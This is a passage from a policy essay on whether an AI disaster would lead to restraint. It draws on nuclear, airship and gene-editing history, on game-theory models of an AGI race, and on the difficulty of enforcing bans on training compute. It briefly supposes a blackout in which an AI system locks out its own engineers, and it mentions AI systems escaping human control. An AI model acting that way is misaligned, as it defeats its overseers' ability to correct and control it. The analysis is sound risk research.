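The Soviet Union restarted the three other reactors at Chernobyl, and the last one ran until December 2000. Russia still operates several modified reactors of the same basic type.

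Italy went much further, closing its last nuclear plants by 1990 after voters backed three antinuclear proposals in November 1987. Voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011, three months after Fukushima, although the government approved a bill in 2025 to allow it again. Italy could give up its reactors fairly easily because it had few and could import electricity from France, which generated most of its power in reactors.

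A country could also reach this decision without a disaster. In November 1978, before either accident, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a nuclear plant that their government had already built.

### Germany, Japan and France after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, but more than 2,000 people, most of them elderly, died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath.

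Germany, more than 5,000 miles away, reacted more strongly than Japan. Germany had been getting about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. It permanently closed eight reactors in 2011, three more at the end of 2021 and the last three in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

Germans had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s. In June 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government, which included the antinuclear Greens, agreed with the plants' operators on a gradual phaseout, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) describes. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. The Fukushima accident happened a few months later, two weeks before a state election that the Greens won. Merkel then returned to roughly the old timetable. The accident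 restored an earlier policy, which fits the view that a disaster leads to restraint where people have prepared for it.

The German decision has held despite considerable harm. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that the phaseout was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because of air pollution from the coal plants that had replaced much of the lost power. After Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Germany in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for only three and a half months longer than planned.

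In June 2026, former managers of German nuclear plants asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz to bring reactors back. They relied on a report, coauthored by a pronuclear group, that concluded up to 14 could run again if dismantling stopped. They conceded that the plants' owners had no interest in restarting them under current rules. Specialists in the economy ministry also doubt that small modern reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). In late November, experts were still calling for a change of course, as Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports. Each dismantled reactor makes a return to nuclear power harder, so the restraint no longer depends only on German opinion.

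Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. It shut them all for inspection, and between September 2013 and August 2015 it used no nuclear power. A new regulator imposed stricter rules on earthquakes and floods, and owners retired many older reactors because upgrading them would have cost too much. The government considered ending nuclear power by the 2030s, but voters replaced it in December 2012 with one that favored restarts. Imported gas and coal were expensive, and nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity.

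By October 2026 Japan had restarted 15 reactors (Nippon.com, 2026, *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*). The latest is at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. The reactor restarted during a global oil crisis, and the plant's cooling pools will run out of room for used fuel in five years (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). The government also allows new reactors, but power companies are hesitating to build them (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*). A data scandal and delays at several reactors have slowed the government's plans further.

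France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors in 2011 and had few alternatives. Its regulator ordered extra pumps, generators and bunkered control rooms, and the state-controlled power company created a rapid response force for accidents. In 2015 France passed a law to reduce the nuclear share to half by 2025, but it postponed the target and then abolished it in 2023. It closed two reactors in 2020 and started a new one in 2024. As of 2026, it has 57 reactors and plans to build at least six more.

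The same accident led Germany to limit the technology and France to adopt safety rules. Japan came close to a limit for several years and then moved to safety rules. Fear alone can't explain these differences, since Japan had by far the most reason to be afraid. Each country's dependence on reactors and its existing political disputes explain much more. The Option Space notes that internationally, governments agreed only on a nonbinding action plan.

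### The Hindenburg and the airplane

The *Hindenburg*, a German passenger airship filled with flammable hydrogen, caught fire while landing in New Jersey on May 6, 1937. It burned in about half a minute, and 36 people died. Newsreel crews filmed the fire, and a radio reporter's anguished description became famous. Germany's other passenger airship stopped carrying passengers within days, and no airline has offered regular ocean crossings by airship since.

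Airships were already losing to airplanes before the *Hindenburg* disaster, though Michael Wooldridge's warning about AI relies on the story that the disaster ended airship travel. Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in October 1936. In 1939 it began flying them across the Atlantic in about a day, while the *Hindenburg* had taken two or three. An airship also needed a crew of dozens, an enormous hangar and good weather, and Germany's airships depended on government money.

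Earlier crashes had been deadlier. The crash of the British airship R101 killed 48 people in 1930, and the crash of the US Navy's *Akron* killed 73 in 1933. Britain gave up airships after R101, but the United States flew another large one and Germany built the *Hindenburg*. A single accident ended passenger airship service only when a better way to cross the ocean, the airplane, was nearly ready.

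The *Hindenburg* fire turned people against hydrogen in passenger airships, though not against airships altogether. The airship's makers decided to fill its successor with helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and refused to sell them any after Hitler annexed Austria. The successor never carried a paying passenger. The US Navy, however, used more than 100 smaller helium airships in the Second World War.

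If the Hindenburg fire had happened in 1910, when airplanes could barely carry a passenger, engineers would probably have kept improving airships. Frontier AI has no obvious replacement that does the same work more cheaply. An accident that would end the use of a declining technology might therefore only interrupt AI development.

### How gene therapy recovered

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. A rare liver disorder kept his body from getting rid of ammonia, but he could control it with drugs and a strict diet. Doctors injected him with a weakened cold virus that carried a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

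The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. They had also omitted from the final consent form that monkeys given a similar treatment had died. The lead scientist, James Wilson, held shares in a company with an interest in the research. The FDA halted all gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute, federal agencies tightened monitoring of trials elsewhere, and investors lost interest. Then several boys in French and British trials developed leukemia from a different gene therapy, which made the whole field look dangerous.

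Researchers kept working, though, and looked for safer viruses. Wilson's laboratory discovered some of the most useful ones. In December 2017 the FDA approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia edited a faulty gene in the liver of a baby, KJ Muldoon, using a therapy they had designed for him alone. His disorder belonged to the same family as Gelsinger's, and some of his doctors worked at the university where Gelsinger was treated.

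Gelsinger's death led to safety rules and delayed gene therapy by perhaps a decade. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because the early treatments mostly didn't work. But nobody seriously proposed giving up gene therapy for good, and patients with fatal diseases had strong reasons to want it to resume.

### The line around edited babies

Most scientists accept gene editing in patients but still oppose making babies from edited embryos. Unlike edits in patients, edits to an embryo can pass to the child's descendants, who can't consent to them.

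In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a simple way to keep it from infecting a child, so the girls faced the risks of editing for almost no benefit. Scientists around the world condemned him within days, including more than 100 in China. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

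The rule against editing heritable genes was much older than the He Jiankui case. A European treaty had prohibited changes to descendants' genes in 1997. At a summit in 2015, leading scientists said that making such changes would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. That year, Congress also stopped the FDA from considering proposals for trials. Because of these precedents, people immediately knew in 2018 what He Jiankui had done wrong. Their reaction is strong evidence that a norm can survive a violation, but it is weak evidence that a shock can create one.

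The norm survived a small challenge soon afterward in the United States, where the ban is part of a spending law that Congress must renew every year. A House subcommittee dropped the ban in May 2019, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited making babies from edited embryos, some with exceptions, and that none clearly allowed it.

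Commercial pressure on the limits around embryo editing grew in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced nearly $30 million to study whether editing embryos could prevent inherited diseases. Its supporters include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would first find out whether this was safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to correct disease genes in embryos.

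The science is improving too. Newer editing tools can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids some of the damage older tools did to embryos. According to calculations in a January 2025 paper in *Nature*, changing several genes at once could, in theory, greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, diabetes and other common illnesses. Until then, embryo editing had seemed useful mainly to the few couples who had no other way to avoid passing on a disease, since most couples at risk can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one.

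Restraint was therefore easy for most of the time the norm has existed, and it will become harder if editing can offer healthier children to everyone. But some of the norm's supporters have a financial interest in keeping it. In May 2025 three organizations of gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Some in the industry had feared since 2015 that a scandal over edited babies would turn the public against treatments for patients, much as the utilities feared that one careless plant would ruin the rest.

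### Accidents that changed little

These cases are all famous, so they are a poor guide to what a typical disaster does. People remember Three Mile Island partly because it changed how Americans thought about nuclear power, and few people would study it now if it had changed nothing.

If 200 serious accidents occurred and 10 changed policy, the chance that an accident changes policy would be 5 percent. But a historian might write about those 10 and only two of the others, and readers would then put the chance at more than 80 percent.

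AI Impacts' catalog of events that shaped policy has the same weakness, since it reports substantial consequences for 10 of its 12 entries. Some of those events had little to do with the technology that people turned against. For example, the catalog links Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops with mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified crops.

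Several serious accidents had much less effect:

- In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, the plant that researchers suspect of the 2017 leak. The Soviet Union moved more than 10,000 people from their homes and kept the cause secret for three decades.
- In January 1961 a small army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. Engineers changed how they designed reactors, but American utilities went on to order 20 reactors in 1966 and 29 in 1967.
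- In August 1975 the Banqiao Dam in China collapsed during a typhoon, along with dozens of others. Estimates of the deaths run from 26,000 to more than 200,000. China hid the scale of the disaster for years, rebuilt the dam and became the world's biggest builder of large dams.
- On April 2, 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet biological weapons plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret weapons program kept growing.

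The Sverdlovsk leak happened five days after Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. The difference in public reaction had little to do with the harm. Americans could watch their accident on television, while Soviet citizens didn't know that theirs was connected to weapons. The Idaho accident was public, so secrecy doesn't explain the reaction to it. But it happened at a remote military site, when most Americans had no strong objection to reactors.

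A better method is to choose a type of accident first and then record what followed each one, as Birkland did with earthquakes and hurricanes. Nobody seems to have done this for accidents across many technologies. Accidents probably lead to lasting restraint far less often than the famous cases suggest, though some forgotten accidents did lead to useful technical repairs.

### What separates the cases

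The availability of a substitute explains much of why restraint lasted in some cases and not in others. Italy could buy electricity abroad, Germany could burn coal, travelers could take airplanes instead of airships, and most couples could have their embryos screened instead of edited. France had no ready replacement for its reactors, and many patients waiting for gene therapy had no alternative treatment. A substitute isn't enough by itself, since Japan could import fuel but still returned to nuclear power when the imports became too expensive.

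Harm that crosses borders seems to matter more for producing treaties than for limiting a technology. Governments adopted two treaties within five months in response to the radiation from Chernobyl, but none in response to Three Mile Island, whose effects stayed in Pennsylvania. The Chernobyl treaties covered warnings and assistance, which required little of governments. Germany closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident, which did the country no physical harm.

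Safety rules also faced less opposition than limits on a technology. Companies often came to support them, because safer reactors ran for more of the year and safer viruses made gene therapy possible. Limits had opponents who would gain from lifting them. The clearest limits, on nuclear power in Germany and Italy and on gene-edited babies, all built on objections that people had raised before the accident or scandal.

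None of these events led directly to acceleration, as Sputnik did. An accident shows how a technology can fail, which may make people less eager for more of it. But the countries that gave up nuclear power did not stop others from using it. China has built dozens of reactors since Fukushima, and the world's nuclear plants produced a record amount of electricity in 2024. A national limit on nuclear power still protects people from accidents at home, but a national limit on superintelligence would protect them much less, because a system built abroad could be just as dangerous to them.

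| Event and place | Outcome | Available substitute | Harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | Safety rules; orders had already collapsed | Coal and spare capacity | No |
| Chernobyl, international treaties | Safety rules on warning and assistance | Not needed | Yes |
| Chernobyl, Italy | Limit on the technology | Imported electricity | Yes |
| Fukushima, Germany | Limit on the technology, already planned | Coal, gas and renewables | Very little |
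| Fukushima, Japan | Safety rules after a long shutdown | Expensive imported fuel | Very little |
| Fukushima, France | Safety rules | Almost none | Very little |
| *Hindenburg* | End of passenger service that airplanes were already replacing | Airplanes | No |
| Jesse Gelsinger's death | Safety rules and a delay | None for many patients | No |
| He Jiankui's edited babies | An existing limit survived and became stricter | Embryo screening for most couples | No |
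| Banqiao and Sverdlovsk | No lasting change | Not seriously considered | No |

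## Whether competition would undo restraint after a disaster

Closing its reactors made Germany's air dirtier, but France gained no power over Germany by keeping its own. A country that stopped developing frontier AI after a disaster might fear that a rival would gain power over it by continuing. That fear could lead it to start again within a year, even if its decision to stop was sincere.

Economists study such situations with simplified models in which each side does whatever gives it the best expected result, given what the other side is doing. These models leave out almost everything about real governments, but they show clearly which assumption a conclusion depends on. Two of them lead to opposite conclusions about how a disaster would affect a race for AGI.

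### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, presents the pessimistic model, in which two countries race to deploy AGI. If the first system deployed is safe, the country that deployed it takes all or nearly all of the prize. If it isn't, the resulting catastrophe harms both countries equally.

Suppose that a country gains 100 by winning and loses 10 by deploying, that each country loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that a system deployed now has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The country that leads can expect 80 percent of 100, minus 20 percent of 200, minus 10, which comes to 30. If it waits, its rival deploys a similar system. The waiting country then gets no prize and still faces a 20 percent chance of losing 200, so it can expect −40, which is 70 worse than leading.

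A warning shot now convinces both countries that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. Leading is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and waiting is worth −200, so leading is still better by 70. The larger loss makes both choices worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is better. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Without a rival, the country would have deployed before the warning shot, when it expected to gain 30, and refused afterward. With a rival, it deploys both before and after the warning shot. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and a more damaging catastrophe makes that region larger. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan contrasts this with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding.

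A warning shot can even speed up a country that thinks itself safer than its rival. Suppose it believes that the rival's system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its own has a 20 percent chance. The advantage of leading over letting the rival win rises from 90 before the warning shot to 170 after it, because a rival's win now looks much more dangerous. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' work in roughly this way.

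The warning shot might change other numbers too. If it convinced both countries that a system had only a 40 percent chance of being safe, the advantage of leading would fall from 70 to 30, because the prize would be less likely. Waiting would become the better choice only if that chance fell below 10 percent. But a spectacular AI cyberattack might instead persuade generals that winning was worth 200, which would raise the advantage of leading to 150.

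### When waiting makes everyone safer

The harm from a disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that a rival would deploy just as soon, and just as carelessly, if the other country held back. In the model, extra research time makes AGI safer. But Tan compares leading with following at the moment when someone is about to deploy, so a country that waits gives no one more time for research.

Suppose instead that a rival spends another year on testing when it no longer feels chased, and that this halves the risk of disaster to 10 percent. Before the warning shot, waiting is worth −20 and leading is still worth 30. Afterward, waiting is worth −100 and leading −130, so the country waits. The harm from a disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, because the country can now make a disaster less likely by waiting.

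| If a country waits | Advantage of leading when a catastrophe costs 200 | Advantage of leading when it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival deploys with the same 20% risk | 70 | 70 |
| Its rival deploys with a 30% risk | 90 | 170 |
| Its rival takes more time and the risk falls to 10% | 50 | −30 |

Waiting can help even if rivals are selfish. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In the model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so the leading company can reduce it alone by pausing.

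The companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. A disaster that made the risk look higher could therefore make restraint possible without causing it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so a company that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone notices. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, a company that cheats undetected for six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing independent evaluators inside the companies could help detect violations sooner.

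### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, reaches the more hopeful result that the AGI race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when a catastrophe would be harmful enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

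Suppose two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss from catastrophe, labeled *c* in the table.

| | A country keeps the normal pace | It accelerates |
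|---|---|---|
| Its rival keeps the normal pace | 60 | 84 − *c* |
| Its rival accelerates | 36 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival keeps the normal pace, accelerating adds 24 to a country's expected winnings but brings on the cost *c*. Once *c* is more than 24, neither country gains by accelerating first, so restraint is stable. The cost only has to exceed this gain from better odds, not the whole advantage of being first, which is 80 here.

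If the rival accelerates, *c* appears in both boxes and cancels, as in Tan's model. Accelerating is then better by 24 whether *c* is 30 or 3,000. So a race that has already started is also stable, and the two countries can end it only by slowing down together.

The two models therefore disagree mainly about what a rival would do if a country held back. Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will continue regardless. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before either has committed, and they assume holding back together prevents the catastrophe. A disaster might help countries move from the first situation to the second, since each government would know the other had seen it too. But each would still need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

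A disaster would also have to alarm both countries. Suppose one in the United States convinces Americans that *c* is 40, while China still thinks it is 10. China then gains by accelerating, because it expects 74 instead of 60. Once China accelerates, the United States expects 20 from accelerating too, instead of −4, so it would race again even though it still believed the race was too dangerous.

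Even the stable outcome in this model involves only limited restraint, because both countries keep working toward AGI. The model also assumes that development at the normal pace causes none of the catastrophic harm. It therefore supports careful development more than a halt, and offers little reassurance to people who think superintelligence is dangerous at any speed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence. Countries either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays only a small part, the model's formulas make a joint pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about nine times as bad, a country should pause even if its rival races.

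That second result goes further than Abraham and colleagues do, but it depends on the odd assumption that the pausing country still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, and winning safely, against a racing rival. In a real moratorium it would presumably have almost no chance. If its chance were zero, the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out again.

A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make a joint pause stable if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter replied that leaders might value winning far more than this ratio implies, because superintelligence could save them personally from aging and death.

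### Companies and countries

Among American companies, the hopeful models fit fairly well, because one government could make all of them slow down at once. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of several competitors soon agreed. Their agreement is also consistent with Tan's model, in which the racers would prefer that everybody stopped. A company pausing alone, as OpenAI had already done, is harder to explain with that model.

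Companies also face losses that they don't share. After the blackout, the company that made the grid system would lose customers and face lawsuits, while its competitors might lose very little. Tan's assumption of equal losses fits human extinction much better than a survivable disaster. A company could therefore have good reasons to avoid causing the next blackout, though these might not make it more careful about superintelligence.

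Tan's model is closer to the situation between the United States and China, since no authority can make both stop and neither can easily inspect the other's laboratories. But the two countries may not be evenly matched. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was "several years behind" in producing advanced chips in quantity, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. A country with a lead of that size could pause for a while without losing it.

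Tan accepts that reliable proof of a rival's weakness would remove the pressure to race. But near the end of the race, the same information could show a country that it is about to lose, and it might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leading country pauses while the one behind keeps racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the loser completely. In one of their examples, a country that races alone gains no more than it would if neither raced. If they are right, the pressure to race is much weaker than Tan assumes.

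However, governments act on what they believe they would gain by getting AGI first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to AGI. Those who thought being first gave an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. After a disaster, officials with that belief might be especially reluctant to slow down.

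American companies could probably keep to a slower pace after a disaster if a law bound all of them. Restraint between the United States and China looks much less secure unless both are alarmed and each can check on the other. The American law might not last without an agreement between the two countries, because the companies could argue that it was helping China.

### Liability and a shared prize

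Tan concludes that a warning shot would slow the race only if it led governments to change the rewards. One way to change them is to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system, but not its rival. In the first example, leading is worth 70 more than waiting. If the leader lost an extra 350 when its system failed, a 20 percent chance of failure would cancel that advantage.

Tan's general rule sets the penalty at twice the damage a catastrophe would do to one country, because someone deciding for both countries would count the damage to each. Nobody would be left to collect the penalty after human extinction, so the developer would deposit the money in advance and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

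The second remedy is to share the prize. In the same example, leading and waiting would be equally good if the follower received about 44 percent of it. If the two countries split it equally, neither would have any reason to deploy first. Tan suggests a treaty with a "windfall clause", in which each country promises in advance to hand over part of its gains if it wins.

A disaster would make liability more likely, at least within one country. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress raised the amount shipowners had to pay, and legislators could impose similar liability on AI companies after the blackout. But liability requires an authority that can collect the money, and none exists above the United States and China. A penalty on American companies alone would make the United States more cautious without changing China's choice.

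Prize-sharing seems less likely to follow a disaster. After COVID-19, governments left the terms for sharing vaccines to an unfinished annex, and sharing vaccines means giving up much less than sharing world power. The winner would also have to keep its promise to share when nobody could force it to. Governments do sometimes share costs, as with the Montreal Protocol's payments to poorer countries, but those payments didn't require a great power to give up a military advantage.

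Even without a treaty, a country might make losing the AI race less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States' AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would find it harder to turn an early lead into lasting dominance. A disaster could easily create support for this, because politicians could present resilience as protection. The country would then have less to fear from delaying AI development, but it could still choose not to delay.

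### A disaster that comes too late

Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let both countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If careful development earns more in the meantime and AGI is probably far off, those earnings can keep both countries from racing. If AGI could arrive next month, the earnings hardly matter, and a threat to retaliate later deters neither country.

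Governments might also lose the practical means to enforce restraint. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who helped propose the "Off Switch", considers how this could happen under a possible agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors could enforce the ban fairly easily today, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, most AI chips are in a small number of large data centers, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

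Enforcement is getting harder, even though chip production remains concentrated. Companies and smugglers are spreading chips to more places, and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years at the slower rate, or about 28 in two years at the faster rate. Inspectors can find a data center with 100,000 chips from its power supply alone, but 28 chips would fit in an ordinary room.

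A ban on training would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that a company has already trained. Running such a model takes only a few chips. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could order the company to delete every copy, but nobody knows how to prove to another country that the company has done so.

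Barnett classifies such changes by how easily governments could reverse them:

| Change | Whether governments could reverse it |
|---|---|
| Countries refuse inspections, or AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Chips spread out of sight, or society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| Training becomes more efficient, or a company develops a dangerous model | Almost impossible |

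Bensinger thought a disaster six weeks before AI destroyed the world would be too late. If Barnett is right, a disaster several years earlier could also be too late, even if it convinced every government. Nobody knows how many years earlier it would have to happen, because no clear sign marks the point after which restraint becomes impossible.

An early disaster leaves more time to respond, but a weaker system will probably have caused it, so people can more easily dismiss it as a fault that engineers will fix. A later disaster might be more convincing, partly because a more capable system caused it, but by then several copies of that system might already exist.

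Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they have decided whether to restrain AI. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small companies to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip production in a few countries. The United States and China could start telling each other where their main data centers are. Some of these steps would give the largest cloud companies even more control over AI, which is a drawback if the danger turns out to be small. But governments could reverse most of these steps later, whereas they couldn't recover chips or models that had already spread.

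## Whether an AI disaster would be blamed on AI and yield a clear rule

In the blackout, everyone knows within days that an AI system turned off the power. The cause of a real disaster may be much less clear. If investigators can't agree on what AI contributed, or if people blame a terrorist or a careless operator instead, AI companies may carry on as before. Even people who blame AI still have to agree on what nobody should do again.

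### Eight criteria for a warning shot

A framework posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 sets out what an AI disaster would need to bring about effective restraint. It was written by people who support the call by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and others for an immediate halt to more capable general AI, and who wanted to know whether it makes sense to wait for a warning shot first.

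The disaster has to be *likely*, and *timely* enough that governments can still respond. It has to be *visceral*, so that people notice it, and *sudden*, because people get used to a danger that grows slowly. It has to be *unexpected*, or nobody will reexamine their beliefs. People also have to see AI as the cause (*attribution*) and turn against further AI development (*backlash*). The framework leaves the eighth criterion, a ready policy response, out of its comparisons because having one ready depends little on which disaster happens.

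Two of its scenarios are a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help and an AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure such as power or fuel supplies.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-enabled attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise | Very plausible, since such attacks already happened without AI |
| Timely | Doubtful, since a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Probably |
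| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may get worse little by little |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attribution | Probably not | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | Probably not | Probably not |

After a pandemic, investigators would first have to work out whether the disease came from nature or from a person. They still disagree about COVID-19, and nobody knows where the 1918 influenza began. If a person was responsible, they would then have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus might hold no sign of it. The best evidence might be in an AI company's records, but the company might not have kept them or might be unwilling to share them. If the culprit had used a model that anyone can download, there might be no records.

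Even clear evidence that AI helped cause a pandemic might not turn people against it. Doctors would be using AI to look for treatments, and governments would want it to watch for the next outbreak. In a hypothetical from *If Anyone Builds It*, a terrorist uses AI to cause a pandemic. AI companies respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defenses, or that the terrorist fooled the AI only because it wasn't intelligent enough. Both arguments could be partly right, which would make them harder to resist.

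An attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI. AI agents can work faster than people, and their speed can reveal their involvement, as it did after a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. An AI company may also notice the misuse and report it, as Anthropic did in November 2025.

How much people notice an attack depends on how far it disrupts their lives. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of the company that ran the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line. They never reached the controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers lined up for gasoline, some hoarded it, and the White House got involved.

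Most of the anger would probably turn into demand for AI defenses. Anthropic was already recommending them when it reported the 2025 attacks, saying that the same abilities that made its model Claude useful to the hackers also made it crucial to defenders. If a hostile government were responsible, the attack would probably be part of a larger crisis, and people would be angry at that government instead of its software. But people might stop believing in AI defenses if attacks kept disrupting essential services after years of using them.

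The paper concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response, so nobody should wait for one. This is a good argument against waiting, but the criteria are less useful for forecasting. Nobody seems to have tested them on a large set of past disasters, and meeting them is clearly not enough to produce restraint. Fukushima met nearly all of them as a warning about reactors, yet Germany gave up nuclear power and France did not.

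The idea that a disaster must be surprising also seems to contradict Holly Elmore's view that a warning works only on people who already have a picture of the danger. Perhaps the most effective disaster would be one that people had heard predicted but hadn't believed would happen.

Both scenarios involve people misusing AI, and AI systems that escape human control are left for later work. A disaster caused by such a system should be more likely to be blamed on AI and to provoke a backlash. After the blackout, there would be no terrorist or enemy government for people to be angry at instead. Companies would also struggle to argue for giving AI more control after a system had locked out its own engineers, though they could still promise a better system.

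### Whether people would blame AI anyway

The best reply to the framework's pessimistic conclusion is that people may blame AI whether or not it was the decisive cause. Even under the framework, public perception matters more here than the true cause. Most people would make up their minds within a week, well before the end of an official inquiry, which might take two years.

People also seem ready to judge all AI by one system's behavior. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) ran two experiments in which Americans read about an office assistant. Some participants read that the assistant was an AI and others that it was human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software.

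In the first experiment, with 720 people, a chatbot's misconduct lowered opinions of chatbot assistants in general about as much as a human assistant's misconduct lowered opinions of human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's did not lower their opinion of humanity.

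Across 13 studies of government services with 3,724 people, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) similarly found that people generalized an AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalized a human official's failure to other officials.

Manoli and colleagues measured opinions just after people had read an invented story, so their study can't show how long the effect lasts. Surveys about driverless cars cover a longer period. Early in 2017, 78 percent of American drivers told AAA that they would be afraid to ride in one. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec 2018) reports that this had fallen to 63 percent by December. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and within weeks the figure had risen to 73 percent.

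Another fatal crash that month involved a Tesla's driver-assistance system. The two technologies were quite different, but an expert quoted in Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* thought the public often "just lumped together" all such vehicles.

Fear of self-driving cars faded and then returned. In 2023, after another series of crashes, 68 percent of American drivers were afraid of them, up 13 points from the year before (Ionescu, 2023, *Majority of American Drivers 'Afraid' of 'Self-Driving' Cars*).

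So people did blame the whole technology, at least for a while, but people can distrust a technology without expecting anyone to give it up. Driverless cars spread anyway. Uber stopped its tests for nine months and sold its driverless car business in 2020, but its competitor Waymo went on to run taxis without drivers in several American cities.

### Who else would share the blame

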